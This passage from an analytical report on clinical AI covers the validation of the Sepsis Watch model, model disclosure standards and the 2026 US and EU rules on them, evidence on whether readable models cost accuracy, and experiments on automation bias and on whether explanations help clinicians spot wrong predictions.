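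*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how clinicians worked with statisticians and engineers from the start. Front-line staff helped design the model, the application that displays its results and the steps that follow an alert. The team therefore had to decide early what would count as sepsis and who would respond to a high score.

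The project team chose to have specially trained nurses from the hospital's rapid response team monitor the application. When a patient's risk is high, a nurse reviews the record and phones the emergency doctor. The nurse is responsible for following up the alert and the doctor for deciding on treatment, and neither has to understand the network. Members of the project team also designed a one-page "Model Facts" label, similar to a medicine label, that gives the model's intended use, its test results and warnings about when not to use it.

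Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) later tested the model at another health system in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*. They used data from 205,005 visits by 101,584 patients to four emergency departments run by Summa Health, a community health system. The model ranked patients very well at every site, with AUROCs from 0.906 to 0.960.

Its precision, also called positive predictive value, was much lower. The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls from catching very few cases to catching all of them. At Summa this area ranged from 0.177 to 0.252, so about three-quarters or more of flagged visits would be false alarms, averaged across those thresholds. The two results are compatible because sepsis is uncommon among emergency department patients.

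Valan and colleagues conclude that the model is robust and portable. The ranking results support this, but several of the researchers, including Sendak and Ratliff, had helped build Sepsis Watch. An entirely separate team should therefore repeat the test. The study also tested only the model's predictions, not whether Summa's patients would do better if doctors received the alerts. No one can tell how much of the model's success came from involving clinicians, because no one built a comparable model without them.

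### What a full disclosure contains

The TRIPOD+AI guideline is a 27-item checklist. Collins and colleagues wrote it for researchers, but a hospital could ask a company most of the same questions.

| What the developer reports | What a hospital can learn |
|---|---|
| Where and when the data were collected, and from which patients | Whether its own patients are similar |
| The outcome, how it was assessed and why it was chosen | Whether the model predicts what doctors need to know |
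| The predictors and when they were measured | Whether the model relies on tests that doctors order when they already suspect the disease |
| How missing values were handled | Whether a missing test result counts as a sign of good health |
| Performance overall and in different groups | Whether some patients get worse predictions than others |
| The model itself, or a way to run it | Whether the published results hold on its own records |
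| Funding and conflicts of interest | Who stands to gain from a good result |

Publishing the model, or at least letting others run it, is the most useful of these because outsiders can then check the rest for themselves. The Epic Sepsis Model was harder to check because it was kept secret. A company can allow outside checks without releasing its model, for example by running it on a hospital's records and returning the scores. The checklist does not forbid restrictions on access, but it includes an item for describing them.

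A paper can satisfy all 27 items and still describe a bad model. To judge quality, readers can use PROBAST+AI, a tool that Moons, Damen and colleagues published in 2025. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. The user then judges whether each area gives cause for concern.

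Suppose a company tests a sepsis model using every score up to discharge, including those from after doctors had ordered antibiotics. If the company reports this clearly, it has met the reporting standard, but a reviewer using PROBAST+AI should still rate the test at high risk of bias. If the company does not say when the scores were produced, the reviewer can only rate the risk as unclear. Good reporting therefore allows outsiders to find a flaw, but only if they have the right expertise and check for it.

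### A model that predicted cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed how much can depend on which outcome a model is built to predict. A large US hospital used a commercial model to help choose patients for a programme that gave extra care to people with complex needs. The model predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the next year. Its makers used cost as a stand-in for illness because sick people usually cost more to treat.

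Black patients at the hospital cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors were among the reasons. Because the model scored patients on predicted cost, it gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers estimate that removing this gap would have raised the share of Black patients among those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

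Several other checks could have missed the problem. The model did not use race as a predictor, so deleting race would have changed nothing. Black and White patients with the same score later cost about the same, so a test of how well the model predicted cost would have been reassuring for both groups. An interpretable model might also have looked sensible, since it would have given higher scores to people with more diagnoses and higher past bills. The problem was the makers' choice to predict cost, and anyone who knew about that choice could ask whether cost reflected illness equally well in all patients.

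The researchers then trained new models on the same hospital's data to predict different outcomes. When the outcome was cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The company repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

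This is strong evidence for disclosing what a model predicts and why, but knowing that the model predicted cost only raised the question. To answer it, Obermeyer and colleagues also needed the model's scores and the medical records of almost 50,000 patients, which outside researchers rarely get. Disclosing the predicted outcome in the model's documentation would have helped only if someone at the hospital had recognized why it mattered and had the data to investigate.

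### What the law requires in late 2026

The US rule that came closest to requiring open development is about to end. Since January 2025, federally certified hospital record software has had to give users 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool it supplies, such as a sepsis alert. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs and how its developer will monitor it. People often call the resulting document a model card.

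The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed abolishing the model card in December 2025. It would also have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final rule removed 14 but still abolished the model card. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule also ended developers' duties to manage the risks of their predictive tools and keep the information up to date. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, apart from a few provisions that start on 1 January, according to GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*.

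According to Nonalgorithmic, the agency's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. The government expects the whole package of changes to save $1.55 billion, so that figure does not show what model cards cost.

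The remaining rules leave gaps. The FDA reviews models that count as medical devices, but US law exempts some software that supports a clinician's decisions. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. Opacity therefore has some legal relevance, since it is hard to see how a doctor could review the basis for an opaque forecast. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. In January 2026 the FDA made its guidance on the exemption more permissive. Nonalgorithmic notes that many of the tools inside hospital record systems fall outside FDA review.

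In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance that asks developers of the models it reviews to describe the model, its data and its performance in different groups of patients. The draft suggests a model card as one way of giving users this information. FDA guidance is a recommendation and, unlike a regulation, does not bind companies. The federal rule against discrimination is binding, but it applies mainly to hospitals and other organisations that receive federal money. They must make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use characteristics such as race or sex, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. A hospital may struggle to do this if the developer will not tell it what information the model uses.

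The European Union's AI Act will require more disclosure, but its main duties do not yet apply. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs approval from an outside body. This covers much of the software that doctors use for diagnosis and prognosis. Makers will have to give hospitals instructions describing the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and need for human oversight and, where appropriate, its training data and performance for particular groups. They will also have to prepare a much more detailed technical file for regulators and approval bodies, but not for the public.

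The Act became law in 2024, and these duties were originally due to begin for medical devices on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year, to August 2028. On either timetable, a hospital buying an AI device in December 2026 cannot yet rely on them, although the older EU rules on medical devices still apply.

### How much makers disclose

Public documents on authorised devices leave out much of what a hospital would want to know. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the public summaries of 692 devices. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests, and fewer than 1% reported anything about their income, education or other social circumstances. For most of these devices, outsiders therefore could not make the kind of comparison that Obermeyer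 and colleagues made.

*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 summaries of FDA-reviewed devices on 17 items, such as the source of the data and the measures of accuracy. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Summaries published after the FDA and its partners issued principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021 scored only about 0.9 points higher, which suggests that these voluntary principles have had a small effect.

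In Europe, Fehr and colleagues (2024) studied the public documentation of 14 radiology products in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*. The documentation contained between 6% and 61% of the information they looked for, with a median of 29%, though the sample was small.

These counts cover public documents. A company may tell the FDA or its customers more, and a hospital can ask for the rest before it signs a contract. But customers do not always get full documentation. In 2022 Lu and colleagues compared the documentation for 12 of Epic's prediction models with the items that 15 published guidelines recommend. For the median model, it covered 39% of those items. The federal requirement for source attributes came later, so documentation may have improved since, but hospitals may find it harder to insist on it once the requirement ends.

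### Who would read the documents

ONC's claim that clinicians rarely open model cards is plausible. A nurse with a sick patient has no time to read 31 items about how a model was made, and many of the items would not help with the next decision.

Mingels and Penders (2026) found something similar when they reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts tended to offer technical details and performance figures. The clinicians cared more about how to use an output and what to do next, and what they needed to know depended on their role and the clinical situation. They came to understand the systems partly by trying them in practice. With only 16 people from one country, the study can't show how common these views are.

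Much of the mismatch could come from how results are presented. An expert might describe the earlier sepsis model as having 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It would probably help a nurse more to know that about seven in ten alerts are false, that the model misses one case in five, and that a patient who looks ill needs attention even without an alert. Both descriptions draw on the same test results, so nobody can write the nurse's version until those results are disclosed.

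It may also be a mistake to judge a model card by how useful it is to bedside clinicians. Nonalgorithmic points out that its main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, and that a large majority of public comments opposed abolishing it. The Dutch interviews support this view, since clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions. If a doctor trusts an alert because a hospital committee approved it, the committee needs good grounds for approving it. But the clinicians also said they had limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors and uncertainty, so their trust in the institution may sometimes be misplaced.

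Hospitals can replace the federal requirement with their own. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into purchase contracts, require new information with each update, and record how often staff override a tool. A large hospital with its own data scientists might manage this, but a small one may have neither the bargaining power to get the documents nor anyone to assess them. A national rule spares each hospital from negotiating separately.

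### Documents written by the maker

The company that sells a model usually writes its documentation, and has an interest in making the model look good. Without lying, it might report results from the hospital where the model did best, or choose a definition of the disease that raises the AUROC. The AUROC of Epic's newer model, for example, varied with the definition of sepsis. Honest developers may also not know about a fault. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, often gave readings that were too high for people with darker skin. Theunissen and Browning attribute this to early tests in a mostly White community. The problem drew wide attention only when another group of researchers compared the readings with blood tests.

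Outside checks can catch some of this. Nonalgorithmic gives the example of WISeR, a US pilot in which companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, will pay for certain treatments. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Clinicians thus approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). The companies earn part of their income from savings on denied requests, so they had little reason to publicise these figures. The figures became public only after a campaign group sued for the records.

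WISeR makes payment decisions, which are easier to review than medical forecasts. But it shows why a hospital should want records of how a tool performs in use as well as the maker's description of it. More theoretically, De Proost examines "institutional distrustworthiness" as a way of working out how people should not engage with medical machine learning. A hospital could apply the idea by treating a maker's refusal to share test results as a reason for caution, even without signs that the model is faulty.

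Disclosure also does not determine who must act on what it reveals. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases in which responsibility for choosing, testing, monitoring or correcting a clinical AI system is unclear or neglected, and includes the cost-prediction model as an example. Agyei proposes assigning these duties throughout a system's life, with procedures for investigating incidents and compensating or otherwise helping harmed patients. The Sepsis Watch team put part of such an arrangement in place by deciding who would respond to each alert before the system went into use.

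### What disclosure adds to a single prediction

Documentation could help the doctor in the earlier example judge how much weight to give the alert, although even a complete and honest account would not reveal whether the man recovering from his operation will develop sepsis. If it shows that the developers trained the model only on emergency patients, the doctor has a reason to be wary of using it after surgery. From a list of predictors, the doctor could also learn whether the score could already reflect the man's normal temperature and blood pressure, even if the model is a deep network. The list would not show how much each input mattered.

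Results for similar patients would help a doctor more than overall results. Suppose the developers report that 30% of all alerts were right, but only 12 of 80 (15%) were right in patients who had recently had surgery. For such a patient, 15% is the better starting estimate, although 12 correct alerts leave a lot of uncertainty.

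## Does a readable model cost accuracy?

A hospital would have little reason to buy an opaque model, however well documented, if it could get the same accuracy from one its doctors can read. Rudin thinks hospitals often have that choice. Others think there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, at least for images, text and signals such as heart tracings. Grote points out that nearly all recent breakthroughs in medical AI have come from deep learning.

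The idea that models must trade readability for accuracy is older than deep learning. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that accurate prediction generally requires complex methods, and he graded decision trees A+ for interpretability but B for prediction. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman judged readable models by weak examples: straight-line regressions and trees built by a 1984 program that did not search for the best tree. Modern programs can find additive models and trees that are much more accurate yet still fit on a sheet of paper.

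She holds that very small models do about as well as black boxes on most tabular data with unpredictable outcomes, but accepts that enormous neural networks dominate image and language tasks. Much of the remaining dispute is about how large the accuracy gap is for particular medical tasks.

### Why a readable model is likely to exist

Rudin's argument starts from the set of models that are nearly as good as the best one:

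{f : L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε}

Here f is any model of a chosen type, L(f) is its loss (how wrong its predictions are on the training data), and ε is the extra loss people will accept. Suppose the loss is the error rate, the best model is wrong for 10% of patients, and ε is one percentage point. The set then contains every model of that type that is wrong for 11% of patients or fewer. Researchers call it the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

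A large set probably has a readable member. Suppose an opaque model's predicted risk of death rises with age along an irregular curve. A developer could replace the curve with a chart that gives one risk for each five-year age band. If the chart never differs from the curve by more than one percentage point, and changes of that size keep the loss within ε, the chart is in the set too. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove more generally that a large enough set of good complex models contains simpler ones, provided that the simpler type can approximate the complex type closely enough.

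Rudin argues that noise in the data enlarges the set of models that are about equally accurate. Suppose ten patients have almost identical records and two of them die. A flexible model might find some detail that picks out those two, but the detail would probably be a coincidence and would not help with the next ten patients. Extra complexity therefore adds little accuracy. Photograph labels have much less noise, because a picture of a chair always shows a chair, so a more complex model can keep improving until it makes almost no mistakes.

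By this reasoning, readable models should do comparatively well at prognosis, where patients with the same findings can have different outcomes, and less well at spotting a fracture on an X-ray. That would be fortunate, because nobody can check whether a forecast is right before acting on it.

The proof does not show how to find the simpler model, and finding it can take a lot of computing. The model may also be simpler only mathematically, such as a polynomial of lower degree, and still mean nothing to a doctor. And because the loss is an average, a simple model in the set may do much worse on a small group of patients than the best model does. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a rule of thumb that the set is likely to be large if several very different methods perform about equally well on the data.

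### Tables of clinical variables

*Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* (2025) fits the theory fairly well. The study trained models on 1,604,422 emergency visits by children in five health systems to predict, from the first four hours of care, whether a child would develop sepsis within 48 hours of arrival. On 719,298 other visits, ridge regression, a form of logistic regression that keeps its weights small to avoid fitting noise, had an AUROC of 0.92. Boosted trees, an ensemble in which each small tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, had an AUROC of 0.94. The more flexible method gained only 0.02, even with this much data in which to find complex patterns.

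Smaller studies give more varied results. In *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on eight datasets from one Chinese hospital. The best were usually boosted trees or TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN* gave three methods the same ten predictors and found a larger gap, though in a small sample.

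| Prediction task | Logistic regression | Best opaque model | Gap in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis in children | 0.92 | 0.94 (boosted trees) | 0.02 |
| Wu and colleagues, dataset 1 | 0.831 | 0.887 (TabPFN) | 0.056 |
| Wu and colleagues, dataset 2 | 0.785 | 0.786 (boosted trees) | 0.001 |
| Wu and colleagues, dataset 5 | 0.887 | 0.901 (TabPFN) | 0.014 |
| Cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease | 0.728 | 0.822 (TabPFN) | 0.094 |

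Logistic regression was the only readable method in these comparisons. It assumes that the log-odds rise or fall in a straight line with each variable, so the gaps may overstate how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. An additive model, which can fit curves, might close part of the gaps. Complexity also doesn't guarantee accuracy. On the first of Wu and colleagues' datasets, a deep network called TabNet scored 0.35, which is worse than guessing.

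Additive models do well in broader tests. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested one with pair terms on 300 tables from many fields, and it ranked in the top third of about 30 methods. In 40 further tests, they cut a region out of the training data and used it as the test set, which is similar to predicting for a kind of patient the model has never seen. The additive model lost less accuracy than boosted trees. This result is encouraging for hospitals whose patients differ from those in the training data, but the tests did not cover shortcuts that fail at a new site.

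However, an accurate additive model is not always easy to read. The one that Dimitriadis and colleagues tested includes a term for every pair of variables, so the 46 variables in the pneumonia data described earlier would give 1,035 surfaces to inspect. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, complains that the surfaces in popular additive models are often too irregular to check against medical knowledge. Koike restricted each surface to a single smooth bump. On six datasets, the simplified models were about as accurate as additive models without pair terms and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pair terms. Making an additive model more readable therefore seems to reduce its accuracy slightly.

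*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that these models also lose accuracy where interactions among many variables dominate. For example, a drug might be dangerous only for old people with kidney disease who also take a second drug. Single-variable curves and pairwise interactions can only approximate an effect that depends on all four variables at once.

The newest opaque models are not far ahead of older methods on tabular clinical data. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, compared TabPFN with twelve established methods on twelve tasks. TabPFN beat the best of them on only two tasks, and most differences were within 0.02. By the rule of thumb above, such close results suggest a large set of good models. But the best established method was an ensemble of trees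 in all twelve tasks, even though the comparison included logistic regression and single decision trees, so the readable methods were always somewhat behind. The group used version 2.5 of TabPFN. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the current version ranks well above its recent predecessors on general benchmarks, so the gap between TabPFN and the older methods may have grown.

When Lotfian Delouee and colleagues translated networks' rules into clinical terms, the AUROC fell sharply in only one of six datasets. The translated rules scored higher than the originals in four datasets and almost the same in another. The exception was the heart disease result mentioned earlier, where the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.72. Those two figures are for single yes-or-no rules, so each is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

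### What a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 means

The sepsis model in the earlier example sends 40 true alerts and 95 false ones per 1,000 inpatients. A readable model with the same sensitivity but a specificity of 88% instead of 90% would send 114 false alerts, which is 19 more. About 26% of its alerts would be correct, instead of 30%.

Despite those 19 alerts, the difference between the two models' AUROCs can look negligible. The AUROCs would be about 0.93 and 0.92 if the scores of patients with and without sepsis followed bell curves of equal width.

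The paediatric researchers reported results at a threshold that catches 90% of cases, according to Belfer. On the same assumption, AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.92 would mean specificities of about 82% and 76% at that threshold. The readable model would then raise six more false alarms for every 100 children without sepsis, or about three if the AUROCs differed by only 0.01 before rounding. Six per 100 would be more than 40,000 extra alarms across the 719,298 test visits. These estimates are rough, but the 82% fits the published results for boosted trees, which imply a specificity of at least 81%.

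Whether the extra alarms matter depends on what happens after each one. If a nurse takes a second look at the child, a few extra alarms may be acceptable in exchange for a model that staff can check. If every alarm leads to blood tests and antibiotics, they are much harder to justify. Belfer also sees a practical drawback to the boosted trees, whose complexity could limit how widely hospitals can use them.

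A gap in accuracy can also mean more missed cases. On Wu and colleagues' first dataset, logistic regression and TabPFN had almost the same specificity at their chosen thresholds, about 67%, but logistic regression detected 84% of cases and TabPFN detected 88%. Logistic regression, the readable model, therefore missed about four more of every 100 patients with the condition.

### Images

For scans, the main alternatives to a fully opaque model are deep networks with readable parts, so the practical question is how much those parts reduce accuracy.

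Opaque and readable models can be compared directly on breast cancer risk. Mirai, an opaque network trained on mammograms from 56,786 patients, estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) found that when they replaced the image of one breast with a mirror image of the other, Mirai always predicted low risk, even for women with lesions that needed attention. They concluded that Mirai relies on differences between the left and right breasts, and built a simpler model, AsymMirai, that uses only those differences.

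AsymMirai keeps the first stage of Mirai's design, a deep network that turns each image into numerical features. In each of the two standard views, it then compares the features at matching places in the two breasts and finds the place where they differ most. It averages the two differences to get a risk score. A radiologist can see which places produced the score.

| Cancer within | AsymMirai (AUROC) | Mirai (AUROC) | Patients |
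|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.79 | 0.84 | 16,314 |
| 3 years | 0.68 | 0.72 | 8,408 |
| 5 years | 0.66 | 0.71 | 5,419 |

Donnelly and colleagues, with Rudin among the senior authors, describe the two models' performance as similar. But the differences are statistically significant in all three rows, and at five years AsymMirai's advantage over guessing is about a quarter smaller than Mirai's (0.05 of 0.21). Under Rudin's theory, the gap should be small because future cancer is a noisy outcome. The result loosely fits this, though the gap is larger than in the paediatric sepsis study.

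The choice of test patients mattered as much as the choice of model. An earlier evaluation of Mirai on the same collection of images had included diagnostic as well as screening mammograms. Removing the diagnostic ones lowered Mirai's five-year AUROC from 0.76 to 0.71. Both models also did worse for African American women. Mirai's three-year AUROC was 0.69 for them and 0.77 for White women, a bigger difference than the one between the models.

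AsymMirai reached a three-year AUROC of 0.92 among 183 women in whom it highlighted nearly the same tissue at successive screenings. If this result is confirmed, doctors would know when to trust the readable model most. But the researchers found this group while exploring their results, so the finding needs to be tested on new patients.

The comparison probably understates how much accuracy a fully readable model would lose, because AsymMirai replaces only the last part of Mirai. A radiologist can see where the breasts differ but not which features the network compared. Conventional risk calculators are fully readable but perform less well. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes a study in which Mirai had a five-year AUROC of 0.67 and the Tyrer-Cuzick clinical risk model 0.61. That study included different women from the AsymMirai comparison, so its figures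 do not show how AsymMirai would compare with the calculator.

Better training might narrow the gap. *Mammo-FM* (2025) rebuilt AsymMirai's design on a newer network pretrained on mammograms, and trained it both to predict cancer and to imitate Mirai's scores.

### Long health records

A patient's record may hold thousands of diagnoses, prescriptions and test results in chronological order. Developers can count these entries, which discards most of the timing, or give the whole sequence to a foundation model, a network pretrained on a large collection of records and then adapted to particular tasks. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reports leaderboard results from EHRSHOT, a public benchmark, for logistic regression and CLMBR, an early foundation model for patient records.

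| Task | Logistic regression (AUROC) | CLMBR (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Long hospital stay | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| New diagnosis of hypertension | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| New diagnosis of pancreatic cancer | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| New diagnosis of coeliac disease | 0.76 | 0.56 |

CLMBR's lead of 0.15 for intensive care is too large for a hospital to ignore. But the simpler method predicted several new diagnoses better, including coeliac disease, where it led by 0.20.

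How developers prepare the data can matter as much as the type of model. Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, grouped the codes in the same benchmark into 388 categories, such as heart disease caused by blocked arteries, and counted each patient's entries from the past year and from earlier. In one version of the test, models using these counts had the best AUROC on five of eight tasks. A system in which language models first summarised the record had the best on the other three, and CLMBR had the best on none. The counts are easy to read, but the models that used them, boosted trees and TabPFN, are not, although Gao and colleagues call them interpretable. The result therefore does not show that a readable model would have performed best.

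A larger study, *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025), tested six foundation models on 14 tasks, using records of more than 6 million patients from two sources. The best foundation models ranked patients better than models trained from scratch for each task, especially when only a few hundred patients with known outcomes were available for training. This advantage often shrank as that number rose to 100,000. Foundation models had little advantage for conditions affecting fewer than 1% of patients. When training data were scarce, the foundation model that ranked patients best was less well calibrated than the simpler models.

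A foundation model pretrained on records from Stanford also did worse at Columbia University's medical centre than the same type of model pretrained there, and worse than the task-specific models. A hospital without the data or computers to pretrain its own may therefore end up with an opaque model that is no more accurate.

The evidence for complex models is stronger in cancer forecasting. In *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025), foundation models predicting cancer three years ahead outperformed boosted trees predicting it one year ahead from diagnoses alone. When the boosted trees also received medications, procedures and demographic details, one foundation model still did better three years ahead for several cancers, including breast, lung and pancreatic cancer. Since boosted trees usually do at least as well as readable models, a hospital that insisted on a readable model would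 probably lose useful warning time.

### What would settle the question for one task

To find out whether a readable model would be less accurate for a given task, a developer can build both readable and black-box models for the same patients, with the same predictors and equal effort. The readable candidates should include a good additive model or an optimised point score as well as plain regression, and doctors should confirm that they can read these models.

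The test should take place at a hospital that supplied no training data, because the models' ranking can change there. In *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model*, TabPFN scored 0.964 and boosted trees 0.890 in the internal test, but at an outside site TabPFN scored 0.858 and boosted trees 0.912. Both models are opaque, and the outside result could be due to chance, but a comparison between a readable and an opaque model could reverse in the same way.

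The hospital should then compare the models at the sensitivity it needs, check their calibration, and decide beforehand how large a difference it would accept. Suppose a ward would tolerate up to 20 extra false alerts per 1,000 patients from the readable model. That model is accurate enough if the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 5 to 15, but not if it runs from 30 to 50. If the interval runs from 5 to 50, the test was too small to tell.

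A single readable model that comes within the limit is enough to show that the ward does not need an opaque one for accuracy. A failure is weaker evidence, because the team may have chosen a poor model from a large set, and another team might find a better one. The case for a real trade-off becomes strong only after several serious attempts have failed on the same task.

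## Do explanations help clinicians tell right predictions from wrong ones?

Even the most accurate model is sometimes wrong, so clinicians have to decide which of its outputs to accept. If explanations help with that decision, clinicians who see them should accept more of the model's correct outputs and fewer of its wrong ones.

An experiment can test whether explanations help clinicians tell right predictions from wrong ones only if some of the predictions are wrong. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants saw only correct advice. Anything that made them more willing to follow the advice would have improved their accuracy, so the study could not measure overreliance.

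The experiment also needs a comparison group that sees the model's prediction without an explanation. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a saliency map. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Without the prediction-only condition, the researchers might have credited "explainable AI" with a gain of six points, most of which came from the prediction.

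Overall accuracy can also mislead. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. These numbers are invented:

| | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 |
| Explanation A | 68 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 82 |
| Explanation B | 72 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 78 |

Both explanations improve accuracy, but B does so only by making clinicians more willing to accept any prediction, right or wrong. If the model were right about only 50 patients and clinicians accepted its predictions at the same rates, they would give about 63 correct answers without an explanation, 78 with A and 60 with B.

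### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

Clinicians often follow wrong advice even when it comes with no explanation. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a grade for each image, though the researchers had made up the system. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

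| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some of this gap probably reflects help from the correct suggestions, so it doesn't measure harm alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists can follow wrong advice, but not how often they do so at work.

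Experience protected readers from AI errors more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* than in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on brain scans, with and without AI. When the software wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. With so few readers in each group, the difference between the two studies may be due to chance.

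Readers can also rely too much on the software when it marks nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Their median sensitivity for cancers the software missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A saliency map might not help much in these cases, because the software has marked no finding for the reader to reconsider.

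Physicians can also rely too much on advice from people. In another experiment Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. If people tend to follow advice from any source that seems competent, explaining the software may not reduce overreliance much.

### Experiments with and without explanations

At least three papers compare people who saw a model's output alone with people who also saw an explanation, and report separately what happened when the model was unreliable.

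*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two similar experiments. In one, 48 factory workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects. In the other, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Both experiments randomly assigned participants to see either the software's score alone or the score with a heatmap of the areas behind it.

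Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Each was assigned three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

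In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) asked 31 medical geneticists to diagnose genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of faces. The geneticists answered first unaided, then again after seeing the software's probabilities. Thirteen also saw a saliency map and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth. The researchers chose the photographs so that the software was wrong on a third of them.

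The table shows how much adding an explanation changed the share of correct answers people gave, in percentage points. For the study by Jabbour and colleagues, the columns refer to the standard and biased models, because a standard model can also be wrong.

| Participants | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers (Senoner and colleagues) | +5.1 | +10.5 |
| Radiologists (Senoner and colleagues) | +9.7 | −6.9 |
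| Hospital clinicians (Jabbour and colleagues) | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Geneticists (Sümer and colleagues) | −4.4 | +0.8 |

Only the factory workers clearly became better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. With heatmaps, they followed 98.6% of the correct outputs, compared with 93.5% without, and overruled 96.9% of the wrong ones, compared with 86.4% without.

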